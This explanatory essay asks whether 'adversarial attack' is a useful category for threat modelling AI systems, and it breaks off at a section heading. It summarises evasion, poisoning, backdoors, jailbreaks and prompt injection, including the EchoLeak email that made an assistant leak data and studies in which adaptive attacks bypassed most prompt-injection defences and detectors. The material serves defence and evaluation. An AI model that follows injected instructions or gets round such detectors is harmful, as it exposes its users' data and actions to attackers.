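# Is "adversarial attack" a useful category for threat modelling and defence of AI systems?

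## What "adversarial attack" covers and what a threat model contains

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system misbehave or reveal information it should keep private. Such a system learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, and attackers can exploit this by tampering with the data, choosing strange inputs or studying the outputs. The vocabulary comes mostly from research on image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "stop sign". People now also use it for attacks on chatbots and AI assistants, and for attacks on spam filters, which predate it.

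A spammer whose advertisement keeps landing in the junk folder changes the words that give it away and resends it until the filter lets it through. In another kind of attack, a stranger emails an office worker whose AI assistant can read both the mailbox and the company's files. The email contains instructions for the assistant, which follows them. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how one crafted email could make it leak an organisation's data without a click from anyone. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on his blog that it had been fixed by June.

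Both count as adversarial attacks in the wide sense, but it is not obvious how the shared name helps a defender. The owner of the spam filter can train it on the new wording. Similar retraining would not fix the assistant's problem, which Willison attributes to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a channel for sending data out.

Still, a single message can evidently belong to both cases. The EchoLeak email had to evade Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, much as spam has to evade a filter. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security vendor Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant, though a vendor's finding is weak evidence of how common such emails are.

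### Narrow, middling and broad uses

The narrow use goes back to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it answer differently. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, keep to this sense in their survey. Given a classifier f, a clean input x that f gets right, and a wrong label ŷ, the attacker looks for the x′ that solves

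minimise ‖x′ − x‖ₚ subject to f(x′) = ŷ

and this x′ is the adversarial example. The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 0 it counts the altered pixels, with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one pixel. Defence research usually turns the problem round: it fixes a limit on the norm, written epsilon, and measures how often a change within that limit causes an error. Such a limit is a perturbation bound.

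In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow recalls coining the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the Szegedy paper. He says the field has no standard definition of the term, and by 2018 he preferred a wider one from *Attacking Machine Learning With Adversarial Examples* (2017), an OpenAI post he co-wrote. That definition covers inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake".

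That definition doesn't require a small change, or even an original input to change. Goodfellow's own example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could tag only as "material". He altered no pixels, but the picture counts because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. Inputs that fail to fool the model can count too. Goodfellow points out that if only successful inputs counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could use it to compare defences. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same definition and argues that most defence papers of the time studied games unconnected to any specific security concern.

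The broad use includes attacks that involve no deceptive input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define poisoning as "adversarial attacks in which an adversary interferes with a model during its training stage". They write that their field covers attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems", and they treat break-ins to the surrounding computers as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also uses the phrase broadly. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the centre offers its framework as a common language for threat modelling, among other things.

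The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems list threats separately rather than grouping them under "adversarial attack". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the rules call for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks, model flaws, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The last phrase is nearly Goodfellow's definition, and the Act calls such inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion".

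These differences matter when someone has to count or certify something. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". The apple fails both this definition and the narrow one, because nobody modified anything. A doctored image that the classifier still labels correctly is an adversarial example for Goodfellow, but a failed attempt at one for the others. None of them would call a poisoned training record an adversarial example, but it is part of an adversarial attack for Vassilev and colleagues, and also for Serban and colleagues, who use "example" narrowly and "attack" broadly within the same few pages. A buyer therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether a supplier who advertises a product as robust to adversarial attacks means pixel changes below some epsilon, any hostile input, or tampering with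 the training data as well.

### The attack families

Goodfellow places the families along a pipeline in which a learning algorithm turns training data into parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and the trained model then turns new inputs into outputs.

Evasion happens at the end of that pipeline, when an attacker gives the model in use an input designed to be misclassified, such as reworded spam. Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data or the model before or during training. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to security software, citing a 2006 attack on a system that generated computer-worm signatures and a 2008 attack on spam classification. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small white square in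 the corner of an image. The model then does what the attacker wants. The attacker usually needs to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

In model extraction, the attacker works out a model's parameters or design, or sends it enough inputs to train a copy on the answers. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. Neither attack needs the model to make a mistake, so both fall outside Goodfellow's definition and count as adversarial attacks only in the broad use of the term. They can also help with the other families of attack. For example, an attacker with a good copy of a model can design evasion inputs on the copy and then use them on the original.

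Two further families of attack target language models. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce what its developer forbids. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the user types the instructions. A jailbreak and a prompt injection may have identical wording, but the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and normally a victim in a prompt injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds that whether a sentence is an injection depends partly on the user's task.

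### The elements of a threat model

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, know and can do, and what the defender stands to lose. Serban and colleagues build theirs from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goodfellow also includes the defender by treating the problem as a game. Each side needs a set of possible actions and a cost function, which assigns a number to how bad each outcome is for that side. Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first and whether the game repeats.

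The spam filter's attacker makes money from advertisements and wants one of them to pass as legitimate mail. Security researchers distinguish targeted attacks, which need one specific wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, for which any wrong answer will do. A burglar facing a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake him for a person with access. Gilmer and colleagues class spam as untargeted, though the distinction makes no difference with only two labels, since each message has only one possible wrong answer. It is more useful to ask, as they do following earlier work on spam, whether the spammer must get one particular message through or would be happy with any.

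An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from white-box access, where he knows it completely, to black-box access, where he knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow warns that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access. He wants them to state whether the attacker knows the type of algorithm, can send test inputs, and sees the model's confidence or only its decision. For example, a spammer who opens an account with the mail provider can send himself test messages and see whether each is marked as spam, but he can't see the filter's confidence, and the provider can limit how quickly he sends them.

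The spammer's action space, the set of inputs or changes available to him, is very large. His message must still deliver the advertisement, but it need not resemble any earlier message, and he can put the text into an image that he draws from scratch. A perturbation bound describes this badly because there may be no original to measure from. If the filter goes on learning from incoming mail, he can also send messages meant to mislead the next round of training. He is then poisoning the filter as well as evading it, in pursuit of the same goal, so a threat model that covered only evasion would be incomplete.

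The order in which the attacker and defender move matters. Goodfellow observes that if the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. A defender who commits first has to withstand attacks designed later with knowledge of the defence, which he calls extremely difficult. Researchers call these attacks adaptive. Spam filtering alternates between the two situations, because the provider and the spammers keep adjusting to each other. The provider's speed of response therefore matters a lot, and a single test of a fixed filter does not measure it.

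The remaining part to specify is each side's losses. The filter can deliver a message, junk it, or perhaps hold it for a closer look. Delivering unwanted advertisements wastes some of users' time, while junking a job offer may do one user serious harm without benefiting the spammer. The provider's losses therefore do not equal the spammer's gains, and a provider that tuned its filter only to minimise the spammer's success would junk too much real mail.

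Most of these entries change in the case of the stranger's email to the assistant. The attacker wants private files or an action in the user's name, and a wrong label is at most a step towards either. He can use any text that the assistant will read, and what he can achieve depends on which tools and data the assistant can reach. The user and the user's employer, neither of whom built the model, bear the loss. Both cases are subject to Serban and colleagues' caution that a threat model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may not resemble any real one.

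### Three tests of a useful category

Some categories in older parts of computer security save defenders work. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or a date, and the database runs it. A developer who learns that a flaw is an SQL injection knows the standard repair, which is to pass commands and data to the database separately. The same repair generally works against later SQL injections, however they are worded, and it belongs in the code that builds the query, so it is clear who should make it. We can test "adversarial attack" in the same way, by asking whether the category identifies a standard repair, whether that repair works against new attacks, and whether it is clear who should make it.

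- Does membership narrow the choice of defence? The category passes if a defender who knows only that something is an adversarial attack can rule out some measures and put others first.
- Does a result against some members predict results against others? This is an empirical matter. It arises within one family, for instance when a defence that researchers tested on one norm meets another, and it arises between families, as when a model hardened against altered images faces poisoned data.
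- Does it show who must act, and where in the system? The candidates include the developer who trains the model, the company that connects it to a mailbox, and the person who decides what the assistant may do without asking.

Whether "adversarial attack" is a useful category can depend on how broadly the term is defined. It might be useful if it covers only small changes to correctly classified images, but not if it covers everything from reworded spam to membership inference.

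## What the attacks have in common, and what one category has given defenders

The best argument for a single category is that the attacks share a mathematical form. The attacker picks the most damaging action open to him, and the defender has to prepare for whichever action that turns out to be. The defender's problem is then

min over θ of ( max over a ∈ S of L(θ, a) )

θ is the model's parameters, which the defender sets by training. S is the set of actions available to the attacker, and a is the one the attacker chooses. L is the loss, which measures how badly the defender does when a model with parameters θ meets action a. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the action that maximizes the loss for a given model. The defender looks for the model whose worst-case loss is smallest.

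Suppose a mail provider must choose between two spam filters. Filter A lets through 1% of reworded spam and 60% of spam that hides its text in a picture, while filter B lets through 10% and 15%. If nearly all of today's spam is reworded, A does better on average. But a spammer who can do either will send pictures to A. A's worst case is therefore 60% and B's is 15%, so B is better under the formula.

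### Evasion, poisoning and jailbreaks in one notation

Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, formalises evasion as an attacker adding a change δ to an input x. The attacker can choose any change in the set S, which contains every δ whose cost c(δ) is at most epsilon. If the cost is a norm, this is the usual perturbation bound. L is the model's prediction error, and the defender tries to minimise the sum of the worst-case errors over all the training examples. The worst case is taken separately for each example because the attacker can change each one differently. Defenders usually approximate the solution by adversarial training, in which they repeatedly find damaging changes for the current model and update it to resist them.

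Poisoning turns this into a two-level problem. The attacker changes the training data D into D′, and S contains the data sets he can reach, perhaps by flipping some labels or inserting some records. The learning algorithm then computes θ from D′ by minimising its own training error, so the attacker has to work out which model each D′ he considers would produce. L measures how well that model serves him. Since the attacker's data helps to determine θ, the defender can choose only the training procedure, including any cleaning of the data. Vorobeychik notes that the attacker's problem is in general extremely difficult, while the defender's often has simpler solutions, such as removing suspicious records before training.

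For a jailbreak, S contains the conversations a user could have with the model, and L measures how harmful an answer the user can get. OpenAI trains models on something close to this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained at the same time as the models it attacked. A rubric scores how close the defending model's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and training rewards the attacker for raising the score and the defender for lowering it. The researchers had to restrict S by hand. They rejected conversations that no plausible user would have, and those in which the attacker supplied the forbidden content and asked only for something like a translation, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new.

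Even attacks that need no mistake from the model fit the formula. In membership inference, S contains the queries an outsider can send, and L is how reliably the outsider can then tell whose records were in the training data.

### Applicants who solve the attacker's problem

The formula also fits people who aren't attacking anything. In Vorobeychik's example, a college admits students by algorithm. A rejected applicant has a limited budget for changing her features, for instance by paying for test preparation, and looks for a change within it that gets her in. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Vorobeychik argues that nearly all its common versions are mathematically identical to adversarial machine learning. In algorithmic recourse, the institution itself works out the smallest change that would reverse a rejection and tells the applicant, so that she knows what to improve.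 Finding that change is essentially the same problem a malware author solves to get past a detector.

Someone who favours a broad category can welcome this, because methods could move between the fields. Vorobeychik complains that too few have. He points to a 2021 paper on making classifiers robust to strategic applicants that never mentions adversarial training, the standard tool for the same mathematical problem in the other field.

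But it also shows that sharing this form doesn't make something an attack. Spammers and students who study for an exam both change their inputs to get a better result from a classifier. The college may be glad if applicants respond to its algorithm by learning more mathematics, but it would object if they lied about their grades. Whether a change counts as an attack depends on which changes are possible and whom they harm, and the formula takes both as given.

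### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The common form does have one practical consequence for every family of attacks, whether the actions are pixel changes or emails. Testing a fixed list of known attacks gives only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. The list is a small part of S, so the worst result in the whole of S is at least as bad as the worst on the list, and may be far worse. Testers use adaptive attacks to try to get closer to the true maximum.

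Researchers working on images learned this by watching defences fail. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, recounts how Carlini and Wagner defeated a training method called defensive distillation, and how Athalye and colleagues then broke seven defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They identified a common fault, which they called obfuscated gradients. A gradient indicates how small changes to an input would raise or lower the model's error, and most image attacks use it as a guide. A defence can obscure the gradient so that standard attacks fail, without removing the inputs that fool the model. In 2020 Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks and measured lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

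*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also cites 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues, in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from top conferences. It lists similar failures of defences against poisoning, backdoors and membership inference, so the pattern extends beyond images and beyond evasion.

A search can also fail because someone programmed it badly. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One attack scored 90.9% in one software library's version and 26% in another's. A developer who tested with the weaker version would have overestimated the model's robustness.

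By 2025 many researchers who built defences for language models had gone back to testing them against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve such defences, choosing methods they thought likely to beat each one. One kind of method used gradients, another trained an attacking model by trial and error, and a third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

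| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt around the untrusted text or the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
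| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Relies on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

An attack can succeed more often if its designer knows how the defence works. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same actions, since the user's request can't have prompted them. An attack designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. The gap was far larger for MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

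These percentages show that the original tests were poor evidence of robustness, but they don't estimate what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power, and when attacking detectors they let the search use the detector's confidence score. They also warn against comparing the defences, because they tested each one using the procedure from its original paper.

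Later studies have found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on one small model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over defences, was 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

The most capable models now resist almost all the attacks in the old fixed tests, and the human attacks from one large public competition rarely work on them either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They built an attacker out of 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts between them in each of 100 scenarios. When the attacker ran on weaker Gemini models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted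 in every scenario for the first 150 attempts, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When the attacker also ran on Argon, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios over 150 attempts and in 66% over the full 320.

For the 66% result, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places outside the model. The attacker's goal was an unrelated but usually harmless action, such as logging a blood pressure reading. A model might refuse more often if the action were plainly malicious.

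Some defences have held up in adaptive tests, which makes the tests more useful than if every defence failed them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a program that checks each action an agent attempts against fixed rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. However, they used one small model and one hand-written adaptive attack, which was probably weak, since it did worse than the ordinary injections. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, in which an automated attacker made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that didn't,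 in 15,000 attacks, was a filter in ordinary application code that checked the model's responses before the user saw them.

### Search and training methods that moved from images to text

Techniques for finding attacks have also moved between families, with mixed results. Gradient search worked so well on images that researchers adapted it to language models. Text is a harder target because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. Nasr and colleagues describe the resulting attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than what skilled people devise. Their own automated search, which rewrote text directly without gradients, succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of their scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

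*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two search methods from jailbreaks to prompt injection. Kurakin and colleagues cite it as evidence that optimisation-based methods work less well on larger and more recent models. The shared category of "adversarial attack" may have slowed research here. Nasr and colleagues say that researchers treated language models like image classifiers and tried to repeat a success that depended on features of images.

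Adversarial training has carried over better from image models to language models. With images, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection, and Nasr and colleagues write that robustness came only from generating new attacks against the model as it learned. Wallace and colleagues compared the two approaches on a smaller language model, and found that training against an attacker that was also learning made the model robust faster, and more robust in the end, than training against fixed attackers. They then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios held out from training, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This is OpenAI's own result, and the model had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

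### Shared names and legal lists

Grouping the attacks under one heading has also made standards and rules easier to write. The list of threats in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with the NIST taxonomy. Legislators would probably have found that list harder to compile if separate research communities had studied each attack under its own name.

The Act does not use the umbrella term, however, and the provider still has to work out which of the listed threats matter for a given product. The list doesn't name prompt injection, so a company whose assistant reads email would have to decide whether a model that follows an instruction planted in an email has made a "mistake" in the Act's sense.

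Testing tools raise a similar problem. Talluri's AUTO-ART toolkit, which he links to the Act and to NIST's risk framework, includes more than 50 attacks, of which at least 37 are for evasion and only three are for model extraction. A buyer who sees that a product passed "50 adversarial attacks" would learn a good deal about evasion and very little about extraction.

### What the formula leaves blank

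The formula applies so widely because it leaves S and L unspecified. Someone has to fill them in from the facts of the scenario before the formula can guide a design. An attacker who can edit one incoming email has a different S from a user who can hold a long conversation. L might be the loss of an employee's files in the first case and the spread of dangerous instructions in the second.

Researchers often choose S by habit. Vorobeychik observes that security researchers traditionally measured the cost of a change with one pair of norms while vision researchers used another, and he attributes the difference largely to convention rather than threat analysis. In strategic classification, researchers often assume linear costs because they simplify the mathematics.

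The choice can even determine which theorems are true. Under the revelation principle, a central result in economics, any decision rule can be replaced by one that gives the same outcomes and under which everyone does best by reporting honestly. Vorobeychik reports a proof by Zhang and Conitzer that this carries over to strategic classification only if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. A perturbation bound breaks this condition, because two permitted changes can add up to one that exceeds epsilon.

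L is also a problem, because a single number leaves out losses that don't benefit the attacker, such as legitimate mail that an overcautious spam filter junks. In the prompt-injection part of their training, Wallace and colleagues therefore rewarded the defending model for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, which is sensible but departs slightly from the formula.

In the usual formula, θ is the model the defender chooses, which suggests that the remedy is a better model. In the EchoLeak case, a company could also have cut the assistant's access to private files or blocked its route for sending data out. If θ instead stands for the design of the whole system, including permissions, the formula covers these options but doesn't help defenders think of them.

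This explains an apparent contradiction between two of the papers. Nasr and colleagues call jailbreaks and prompt injections instances of "the exact same" problems that the field has studied for a decade. Kurakin and colleagues call the two "fundamentally different problems with different threat models". Jamie Hayes, Juliette Pluto and Shuang Song co-wrote both papers. Both statements can be true if the first is about how to test a defence and the second is about what the defence must protect, and from whom. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language-model defences has more in common with computer security, where experts tailor attacks by hand, than with the older work on adversarial examples.

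So the category has mainly improved research methods, by giving researchers a reason to distrust fixed tests and past failures to learn from. It doesn't deserve full credit even for this, because cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows the system, and defenders could have learned that rule from ordinary security. Nor did the category stop people who built language-model defences from forgetting the rule. Nasr and colleagues judge that these developers did worse adaptive testing than image researchers had done ten years earlier.

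The category's clearest contribution to design is the advice to generate fresh attacks during training, but that works only for attacks the designer thought to include in S. A narrower grouping from Narisetty and colleagues is more helpful. It places prompt injection beside SQL injection and other flaws that engineers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. Language has no grammar that marks which words are commands, so they argue that a program outside the model has to enforce the separation by deciding which actions the agent may take. A designer who starts from this grouping knows what to build first, and can use adaptive testing afterwards.

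## What inputs the attacker may supply

In the worst-case formula, S stands for what the attacker can do. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked what S would contain in attacks that someone might actually carry out. The more than fifty defence papers they criticised used roughly the same S, which contained only small changes to correctly classified pictures. Gilmer and colleagues exempted some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism.

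### Five action spaces

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" classifies attackers' action spaces by whether the attacker can choose the starting input and what constraints the finished input must meet.

| Action space | Starting point | Requirement on the finished input | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not his choice | A person can't tell it from the original | None found in 2018 |
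| Content-preserving perturbation | Not his choice | It keeps the original's content, such as the same person's face | Pirated pay-per-view stream |
| Non-suspicious input | His choice | A person would take it for a genuine input | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | His choice | It carries some payload, such as an advertisement or working malware | Spam and malware |
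| Unconstrained input | His choice | None | Stolen phone with a face-recognition lock |

A pirate wants to stream a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it, on a site where a model compares each stream with the copyrighted one. He can't substitute a different match, but he can crop the picture or film a television screen, as real pirates do. His viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because they also want the model to fail. Someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them must similarly keep the victim recognisable, but the people who see those pictures are bystanders rather than accomplices like the pirate's viewers.

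An attacker who hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement has more freedom, because any innocent-seeming sound will do. Researchers have built commands that people hear only as noise, and others that are 99% similar to an ordinary recording. The device's location determines which kind arouses less suspicion. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the scenario is fragile. It needs a person within earshot who must not become suspicious, and a voice assistant that doesn't confirm the command aloud.

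Malware authors can write any program that still does its damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) explains why a perturbation bound makes little sense here. Some detectors examine a program's requests to the operating system. If an attacker replaces a request to write a file with a request to read one, the malware may stop working. It is also unclear whether replacing the file write with a file read is a smaller change than replacing it with a write to the system's registry of settings.

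The thief with the stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera, since nobody is watching. In another scenario, cameras scan for the faces of a banned group while guards watch the entrance for anything odd. Any member of the group may try to get in, but their disguise must look like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, they could wear any disguise. A company that sells face-recognition models therefore can't work out S from the model alone, because S also depends on whether guards are watching the entrance.

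The action space can also help a defender choose a defence. Gilmer and colleagues repeat a suggestion that voice assistants should notify their owners whenever they receive a command, which would spoil an attack that depends on nobody noticing. Notifying the audience of a pirated boxing match would not help, because the piracy doesn't depend on the audience being unaware of it.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports a search for real products or services whose attackers would need to change an input imperceptibly, which found none. A subtle change would often help attackers, since it might let them deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't find an imperceptible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input.

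### Goal, knowledge and order of play

The same taxonomy covers the attacker's goal and knowledge, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. Gilmer and colleagues assume that the attacker's goal is a labelling error. If he has an easier way to get what he wants, such as knocking over a stop sign instead of disguising it, they take this as a warning that the game leaves out something about the system's security.

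How much an attacker knows about a model depends on how it is deployed. For example, a social media site that bans people the first time they upload a forbidden picture gives an attacker very few chances to study its filter, so assuming that he knows the model completely may be too pessimistic.

A defender who moves after the attacker needs only a reactive defence, which recognises attacks already in circulation, while one who moves first needs a proactive defence, which also works against attacks that nobody has designed yet. Several researchers published detectors without saying which kind they meant. Carlini and Wagner then showed that these detectors fail as proactive defences, but did not discuss whether they might still work as reactive ones.

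A partial defence may be worth having when attacker and defender face each other repeatedly. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to cope with deliberately misspelled words. A determined spammer could still beat the filter, but spammers were using such misspellings at the time.

### The standard rules

Nearly all the defence papers in the survey gave the attacker a picture x drawn at random from the data, with its correct label y. He then looks for the change δ that solves

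maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

L is again the model's error, and ε the perturbation bound. If δ* is the change he finds, the usual measure of success is

average over (x, y) of 1[ f(x + δ*) ≠ y ]

f gives the model's label for the altered picture, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average is the share of pictures for which the attack works. Most researchers report the accuracy that remains, and call it adversarial robustness.

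This measure uses the worst change to each picture but averages over the pictures, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst picture. It also depends on how well the attacker searches. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign of a poor search that they call hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. For example, some papers reported higher robustness to attackers who knew the model's internals than to attackers who didn't. The better-informed attacker could have ignored that knowledge, so such a result means the search failed.

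Researchers offered various scenarios to justify these rules, most of which Gilmer and colleagues found unrealistic. In one, a driver subtly alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But people may review the camera's pictures, and a misreading would guarantee a review. The driver would do better with simulated mud or a spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs. In another, an attacker alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would see the discrepancy, so ordinary forgery is more attractive.

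### Why a norm is a poor measure of what people see

The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable action space. A change with a small enough norm is invisible, but many changes that people hardly notice have a large norm. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture by one pixel. The norm compares each pixel with the one that used to be in the same place, and the two differ greatly wherever the picture has a sharp edge. If the picture consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a sideways shift swaps black and white, so every pixel changes by 1, the maximum possible. A typical bound on the change to any pixel is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is the example used in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

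Raising ε does not solve this, because pictures at the same distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or obviously different. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a rose hip, where changes of equal size under the ∞-norm may preserve or alter the true label. A bound tight enough to exclude every change of label would also exclude harmless changes, so a perfect robustness score may be neither achievable nor desirable.

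Researchers have also tried distance measures learned by neural networks, which may track human perception better. Gilmer and colleagues found this awkwardly circular, since the purpose was to measure the robustness of neural networks, and attackers can fool the learned measures too. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they are looking for differences, which no distance between two pictures can capture.

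### The MNIST demonstration

Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The defence allowed for changes of up to 0.3 in each pixel's brightness, and nobody had broken it under that rule despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues replaced the rule with content preservation, which let the attacker make any change that left the original digit clear. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, as foreground and let the attacker change the rest freely. The model's accuracy under this attack was 0%.

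They also tried an attack that required no knowledge of the model, its design or its training data. It drew a line across the picture at a random angle and checked whether the model now made a mistake. The attack found an error after a median of six queries.

The 0% did not surprise them, because Madry and colleagues had designed the defence only for the 0.3 limit. Although this was only one defence on a very simple set of pictures, it shows that an excellent score within a perturbation bound can be worthless as evidence about content-preserving attacks. A larger ε would not have helped, because the altered pictures were so far from the originals that a bound wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

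Gilmer and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which is to collect several families of content-preserving changes, train on some and measure errors on the others. They concede that this would not account for a clever attacker, but it would avoid relying on a search for the worst case, which had misled many researchers.

### The test set attack

The standard rules allow an attack that does not change the input. In the test set attack, the attacker sends ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this attack with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. People on Twitter fooled the app with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without expertise in machine learning.

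Every defence in the survey made some errors on ordinary test pictures, so this attack would work against all of them. Many made more such errors than an undefended model, which left them more exposed to the attack. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers should assume that a higher error rate on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took the attack seriously but argued that reducing ordinary errors would not stop it. If a model's error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake, which he can then send again and again. Over m inputs, the error rate he achieves is about

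(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow gives an example using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 10,000 test pictures. If a model has a 2% error rate, an attacker who can send it 10,000 inputs finds a mistake after about 50 attempts. Sending that same input for the remaining attempts raises the overall error rate to about 99.5%. To limit the attacker to a 5% error rate, the model's ordinary error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks that many tasks are too ambiguous for any model to achieve this.

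He concludes that a secure model must keep changing during use. His simplest example refuses any input it has seen before, so an attacker can exploit each mistake only once. He doesn't propose this as a real defence. Attackers could vary the input slightly, and the model would also refuse legitimate repeats, as when two people receive the same email and both check it for spam. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of inputs that it gets wrong in advance.

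The danger of the test set attack depends on the scenario. In Goodfellow's examples, an attacker who tries different pairs of patterned glasses at a guarded entrance risks arrest each time, but someone trying to get a fake picture past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass. The attack is also much weaker when the attacker needs a specific error. For example, a speech recogniser has so many possible outputs that an attacker could wait almost forever for the sentence he wanted.

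### Disagreement among the authors, and the case for a toy problem

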